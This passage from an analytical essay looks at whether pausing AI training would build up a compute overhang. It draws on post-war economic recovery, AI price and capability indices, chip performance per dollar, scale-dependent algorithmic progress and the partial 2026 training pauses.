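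The broad facts give some support to each side. Growth in Western Europe stayed fast until the early 1970s, long after output had passed its pre-war level. Jánossy's account allows for this, but simple repair does not. Japan's output, however, rose far above any plausible extension of its growth between the world wars, and a return to trend can't explain that excess. The result also depends on how a historian treats the Great Depression, as it does for American car sales, because leaving those years out gives a steeper trend and a larger gap to close.

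A rival explanation is that poorer countries were adopting methods already common in the United States. If so, growth should have been fastest in the countries furthest behind the United States. Jánossy's thesis instead predicts that growth was fastest in the countries furthest below their own past trend. After 1945 these were often the same countries, so a regression that includes both gaps has only a few cases that can distinguish the two explanations.

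Even if Jánossy was right, there are several reasons why catch-up may be common for economies but rare for single technologies:

- An economy never stops completely. People went on working, repairing and teaching through the war, while a ban on one technology can end the practice that keeps its special skills alive.
- After a war, suppliers and customers recover together, and each creates demand for the other. The makers of a banned product return to a world in which their workers have found other jobs and their customers have found substitutes.
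- An economy can regain its trend by making different things. If shipbuilding never recovers, cars or chemicals can make up the loss in the total, but a single technology has to recover by itself.

The pause is also the reverse of the usual overhang. In Jánossy's account, skills improved while the physical means of production collapsed, and investment could replace those means using existing methods. Rebuilding a familiar kind of factory is easier than developing five years' worth of new designs. Post-war recoveries are therefore good evidence that skills can survive an interruption, but weak evidence that a held-back technology would leap ahead.

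### When a historian can count capacity

General industrial capacity can count as an input if the historian measures it independently of the paused technology's output. Suitable measures include floor space, machine tools and trained workers in related industries. National steel production would be unsuitable for a study of steelmaking, and doubtful for any technology that used a large share of the country's steel.

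The capacity must also be transferable to the paused technology within the period in which the historian looks for catch-up growth. If converting factories and retraining workers takes three years, general capacity cannot explain a leap in the first year. The historian therefore needs evidence of actual transfers, such as managers moving from car companies to aircraft plants, because a large total capacity may consist mostly of equipment that nobody can adapt.

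Finally, a shortage of capacity must have been limiting the technology before the pause. High utilisation, long working weeks and growing backlogs of orders are signs of this. The US Navy of 1934 and peacetime aircraft makers fail this test because the Navy was short of money and the aircraft makers were short of orders. Alcohol after Prohibition is a doubtful case because demand was weak.

General industrial capacity would have counted as an input to aircraft production at the end of 1942. Aircraft plants were running far longer than usual, the average production worker in the median plant had been working almost 50 hours a week, and the armed forces wanted more aircraft than they could get. If an outside cause had stopped aircraft production then, while other factories kept expanding and training workers who could build aircraft, the added capacity could have produced an overhang in the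 number of aircraft. It would have had much less effect on their speed or range, which depended on new designs.

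## The same choices applied to AI and its chips

Researchers now measure AI in all the ways that historians measure older technologies. For cost, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimate how quickly AI gets cheaper. For quantity, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the supply of and demand for tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies count and bill text. Most of the figures for AI's inputs come from Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), and the summaries in its *Our latest work*. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses a technology-specific metric called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes in half of its attempts.

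| Kind | Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost | Price per token at a fixed capability | Falls about 40% a year | Zhu |
| Quantity | Tokens | Demand growing much faster than supply | Epoch AI |
| Specific metric | Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises 14 points a year | Epoch AI |
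| Specific metric | Time horizon | Unreliable for the longest tasks | METR |
| Input | Chip performance per dollar | Rises 49% a year | Epoch AI |
| Input | Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Grows 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Input | Total computing power of AI chips | Has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Input | Capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory | Grew 4.6 times in a year | Epoch AI |
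| Input | Electric power | OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 | Epoch AI |

### What prices would show during a pause

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices listed on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To find the gain due to algorithms, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition leaves sellers little room for a markup. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a gain of about three times a year.

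This split depends on which hardware series is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts hardware progress at about 1.3 times a year and algorithmic progress at 3.22 times a year on a set of graduate-level science questions (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). If hardware instead improved by 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's more recent series, the same total would imply algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues also define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better training data.

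If a ban stopped all work on better models for three years, hardware improvement alone, at 1.3 times a year, should cut the cost of running existing models by more than half. But posted prices might hardly reflect this. Zhu compared two price indices for January 2025 to July 2026. The first, which tracks each model's price while it is on sale, fell by about 7% a year. The second, which estimates the price of a given level of capability across all models on sale, fell by about 40% a year. The difference comes from new models, which enter the market at about the same price as the models they surpass. A ban would remove this source of decline, so a historian with only the price series would see it go nearly flat and might conclude that the inputs had stopped improving too.

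Prices can also stop falling when nobody has paused anything. Zhu's capability-adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026, although its margin of error allows for a moderate fall. Two months of 2025 account for half of the index's total decline, because prices drop in steps when important new models arrive. A historian could easily mistake the flat months for a pause and the next drop for an overhang.

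The size of the annual fall is also uncertain. It ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu treats errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks go into them. These prices are also per token, and a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. The first version of Zhu's paper gave a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result because the data had only one measurement of token use, from the summer of 2026. Applying that measurement to earlier months leaves it unclear whether the price per task rose or fell.

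In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, far more than 40%. According to Zhu, that estimate follows the cheapest way of reaching each level of performance, across all models and settings, whereas Zhu's index averages over the whole market. The cheapest route is closer to what an overhang study needs, since the question is what someone could do with the inputs available. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cheapest route, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

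A third measure, the cost of running the best models on a benchmark, shows the opposite trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and generate more text before they answer. On the science questions, progress at a fixed price was about half as fast as progress overall. If developers resumed after a pause with much larger budgets, the extra spending alone could make scores jump.

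### Tokens, test scores and time horizons

Tokens served would be a poor measure of progress while computing power is scarce. If customers want more tokens than companies can supply, the number served depends mainly on how many chips the companies have and how well those chips run. A historian who compared tokens served with the stock of chips would be comparing the input with itself, as with steel output in a study of steelmaking. A ban on training new models would probably not interrupt the growth in tokens, because companies could keep adding chips to serve the old models.

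The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to measuring the capability that worries people. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still compare models after individual benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

The index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models of the older kind gained only 6 points a year. Suppose a government had halted AI for a year from the middle of 2024, and developers had introduced reasoning models when the ban ended. Progress would have resumed at more than twice the earlier rate, and after nine months the index would have been back on its old trend line. It would have looked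 like a full overhang, even though a new method had caused the acceleration and would have caused it without a ban. (Some of the work on that method might have gone on during the ban, which would make the case harder still to classify.)

Showing overhang depends on measuring distances on a scale, because growth has to be faster after the pause than before it. In Zhu's audit, removing six benchmarks that the models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But under one treatment of the data, the estimated annual fall in price went from 59% to 32%, because the distances between the models had changed. Zhu's scale differs from Epoch AI's, though the two rank models similarly. Epoch AI revised its method in November 2026, so a study of a pause around that date would need scores from before and after the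 pause to be calculated with the same method.

METR's time horizon has units anyone can understand, and a doubling means the same thing at one hour as at eight. But METR warns that its measurements become unreliable for very long tasks, and the best systems have reached that range. If a pause began now, the starting point would be uncertain, and a later jump could reflect a new set of test tasks as much as a better system.

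Neither metric measures usefulness directly. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index at the time, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A pause could leave a much larger overhang in test scores than in work an employer would accept.

### How much the input would grow in three years

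The choice of input measure matters even more. If current trends held through a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much chip performance at the end of it, which is the relevant figure for a developer with a fixed budget. The chips sold each quarter would have about 16 times as much total computing power, which is the relevant figure for a developer that keeps its share of the growing market. All the chips in existence would together have about 36 times as much, a rough ceiling on what the whole world could use.

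The ceiling is probably too high. The total has grown so quickly because sales surged in 2023, when the computing power of new chips rose about sixfold. Since 2024 new computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year, and if that continued, growth in the total would slow towards the same rate. At that rate, the total would grow by a factor of just under 100 over five years, compared with about 390 at the faster rate.

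Training compute for the leading models has grown faster than any of these, at about five times a year since 2020, but it should not be the input in a study of overhang. A ban on large training runs stops its growth directly, so it is part of the paused technology. The input is whatever would let developers train larger models after the ban. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on a training run has grown by about 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar by about 1.5 times, which together roughly account for the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips contribute only about a quarter of that growth. The rest comes from higher spending, and money for training accumulates during a pause only if investors choose to provide it.

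The best pair of measures for revealing an overhang would be a capability score at a fixed training budget and chip performance per dollar. If scores at the same budget jumped when a ban ended, by about as much as expected from the cheaper computing, the chips would be a good explanation. The ordinary index, which takes the best model at any budget, would mix this effect with the effect of higher spending. Pairing chip performance per dollar with the price of reaching a fixed score would be misleading, because that price already includes the cost of chips, just as the cost of a steel bridge includes the cost of steel.

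### What is in short supply in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that computing power is the input that limits the use of AI. Epoch AI argued in May that if current trends continued, a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for the long-context workloads that AI agents create. It expected the price of the best models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Its overview of AI chips, updated in November, explains why demand still exceeds supply. Money seems to be less of a constraint for now, since an August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

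But computing power itself combines several inputs. An AI chip needs fast memory to feed it data, fast links to other chips, and a building with enough electricity. Epoch AI's newer index of inference performance takes memory and communication into account. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the capacity for simple 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A historian who tracked only arithmetic would have missed more than a third of the growth, measured in logarithms. The faster growth also suggests that memory and communication had been limiting chips' capacity to run agents, although it doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

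The evidence on electric power is less direct. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity two years running, so a large buyer could evidently obtain it. But the largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, about the consumption of a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that size takes 2.1 years to build. Even if electricity is not the scarcest input today, nobody can add much of it in the first months after a ban.

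A shortage of chips for serving customers also doesn't prove that compute limits the capability of the best models, because a company could have that shortage and still give its researchers all the chips they can use. Serving and research are connected, since companies can often move chips between them and every large training run therefore costs some revenue. How strong that connection is remains an open question.

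The input that limits the size of a training run could change during a pause. Suppose a developer's budget buys enough chips for a run of size 1, and its sites have enough electricity for a run of size 2. After a three-year pause, the same budget buys enough chips for a run of size 3.3, but the sites have only enough electricity for 2.5. The developer can do a run of size 2.5 immediately, but must wait for new power to go further. A historian who measured only chips would overestimate the jump by about a third.

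The scope of the ban also matters. If companies could still sell access to existing models, serving customers would probably use up the new chips, and developers would have to reclaim them or outbid other users when the ban ended. If the ban also stopped the use of AI, the chips would sit idle and developers could use them as soon as it ended. Design would then probably limit progress more than chips, because researchers would have no experience with runs as large as the available chips allowed.

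### Do better algorithms need more compute?

So far we have treated algorithms and chips as separate factors that can be multiplied together. Several recent papers cast doubt on whether this is possible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that developers could match a 2012 result with 1/22,000 of the compute.

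The researchers first trained small models with one improvement removed at a time. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of only 7.9. Even after the researchers added estimates from other papers for things they had not tested, the total was less than 100.

They then trained LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, and Transformers, which have since replaced them in language models, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more compute. When they extended these trends to the amounts of compute used in 2023, and included a better rule for dividing compute between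 a larger model and more data, the total gain in efficiency was 3,360-fold. The new architecture and the new rule, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold.

The extrapolation is long, because the 2023 budget is more than a million times 10^16 operations. A small error in the slope for LSTMs could change the exact multipliers a lot, and better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, and the small-scale result needs no extrapolation.

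*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar result from another set of experiments. It sorts known improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. On a small model, the compute-dependent improvements had no effect or slightly harmed performance, while the others helped at every scale tested. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates annual efficiency gains by assuming they are the same at all scales. It acknowledges that progress might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, and that there was too little data to check.

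If the gains do depend on scale, a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, as Stein-Perlman suggested. Researchers might miss methods that help only above the cap, because such methods can look useless in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress substantially. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would slow progress less than one far below it, since researchers could still test ideas at the present scale. But the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement during a pause, threefold a year, still looks too high.

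The dependence on scale also makes it harder to identify the cause of a jump afterwards. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year only because developers train the same modern design with more compute. The study assumes that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in compute after a pause would appear as a fivefold improvement in algorithms, even if the algorithms had not changed. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it would appear as no improvement. A historian who wants to work out how much of a recovery came from better design and how much from more compute therefore has to choose the reference design first, and a recent one is safer.

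### The dispute over chip demand

An online exchange in 2024 quantified the disagreement about chips. One writer argued that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs: chip research, chip factories, power, buildings and new researchers. Because many of these steps have to happen in sequence, working through an apparent overhang after a pause might take developers almost as long as it would have taken to make the same progress without the pause. The writer also pointed to a recent shortage of AI chips, arguing that if manufacturers had been too cautious to meet demand in a boom, they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

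A critic replied with an example in which a pause lasts three years and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, releases three new generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much compute. The critic argued that algorithms would improve at least as much, giving a combined gain of 64 × 64 = 4,096. If the largest developers were also willing to double their spending each year, the next training run would be about 32,000 times as large in effect. The critic attributed the shortage to Nvidia's market power and to physical limits on how fast anyone can build. The critic also expected demand to survive a pause, because people would keep using existing models and Nvidia also sells cards for video games.

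The figure of 64 is far too high. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 3.3 over three years, or 4.6 at the top of the interval. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, so even the gain over nine years was well below the 64-fold gain the critic expected in three.

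Part of the error is that the critic took the speed of one gaming card relative to its predecessor when running a model and treated it as performance per dollar. New chips also cost more, and the GB300, which is about 200 times as powerful as the P100, costs 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI's series has limits too, since it uses the peak figures on specification sheets, and chips have recently improved faster than those figures at running AI agents. If that advantage of 4.6 over 2.6 lasted for three years and applied in full to each dollar, the factor would be about 18, still less than a third of 64.

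The critic has the stronger argument about demand, at least for a pause in training alone. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and much of what they do use serves customers. Demand for tokens exceeds supply, so other buyers would probably take many of the chips freed by a training ban. Projects already under way would also continue, and a data centre that takes two years to build would often be finished before a short pause ended.

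That could change. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. As their share rises, a ban on their work would remove more of the market. Video games are no longer much of a safeguard either, because the chip industry now builds its main products for AI. Quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. A ban on both training and use, or one that investors expected to last, would remove the reason for most of that spending.

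The table combines the disputed points for a three-year pause. It assumes that progress without a pause would be 15-fold a year, with a fivefold gain from training compute multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms. The last column shows how many years of that progress developers could regain at once.

| Assumptions about the pause | Chips per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Combined gain | Years regained |
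|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | 32,768 | 3.8 |
| Current trends, spending doubles each year | 3.3 | 27 | 8 | 710 | 2.4 |
| Current trends, spending unchanged | 3.3 | 27 | 1 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Research stops, spending unchanged | 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Research stops, chips improve at half their usual rate | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The critic's figures give almost four years of progress after a three-year pause, which is implausible because AI would end up further ahead than if nobody had paused. With current trends, the overhang is still large if algorithms keep improving, but it shrinks to a few months if research stops as well. Slower progress in chips, which the two sides argued about most, makes the smallest difference in the table. One participant in the exchange came close to this conclusion. They expected only hardware to improve under a thorough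 pause, but about 90% of the overhang problem to remain if governments restricted only the largest training runs.

The middle rows are probably too high. They depend on algorithms improving at full speed without larger training runs, which the experiments on scale make doubtful, and on developers being able to turn money into a huge training run on the first day. They also depend on spending doubling, which is not certain. Companies that had not released a better model for three years might find investors less willing to pay for one.

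### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in 2026, but the pauses were too short and too limited to test directly for overhang. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, even a complete halt of one month would leave it 1.2 points below its trend, less than the gap between any two of the three leading models in September. Chip performance per dollar would rise by about 3% in that month. It would rise by about 14% over a four-month halt, which is still far too little to produce a recovery that anyone could distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

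Other work also continued. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and by the middle of November newer models from both companies led the index. Because the index covers models that outsiders can test, it dates progress by release. A company could therefore pause some training, release an already finished model, and appear not to have paused. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, so they could stop the work they needed least, a choice that a government ban would not allow.

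The companies could learn more from their own records, which show how much compute each interrupted run had used, what the researchers did during the interruption, and how the model scored at the same compute budget before and after. Comparing these runs with uninterrupted ones would show whether they caught up. It would still measure the progress lost to an interruption more than the gain from better chips, because the chips hardly changed.

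How a longer pause ends may matter more than any of these measurements. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually instead of one that expires. Suppose training compute would have grown fivefold a year but is held flat for three years, leaving it at 1/125 of its old trend. If the ceiling then rose tenfold a year, developers would need about seven years to catch up. Growth would be faster than before the pause, but three years of progress would not arrive all at once. A participant in the 2024 exchange preferred to delay chip factories, arguing that five lost years of construction take longer to make up than a gap in software. Such a delay would limit the input itself, so less overhang would build up, but it would also hold back everyone else who needs the chips.
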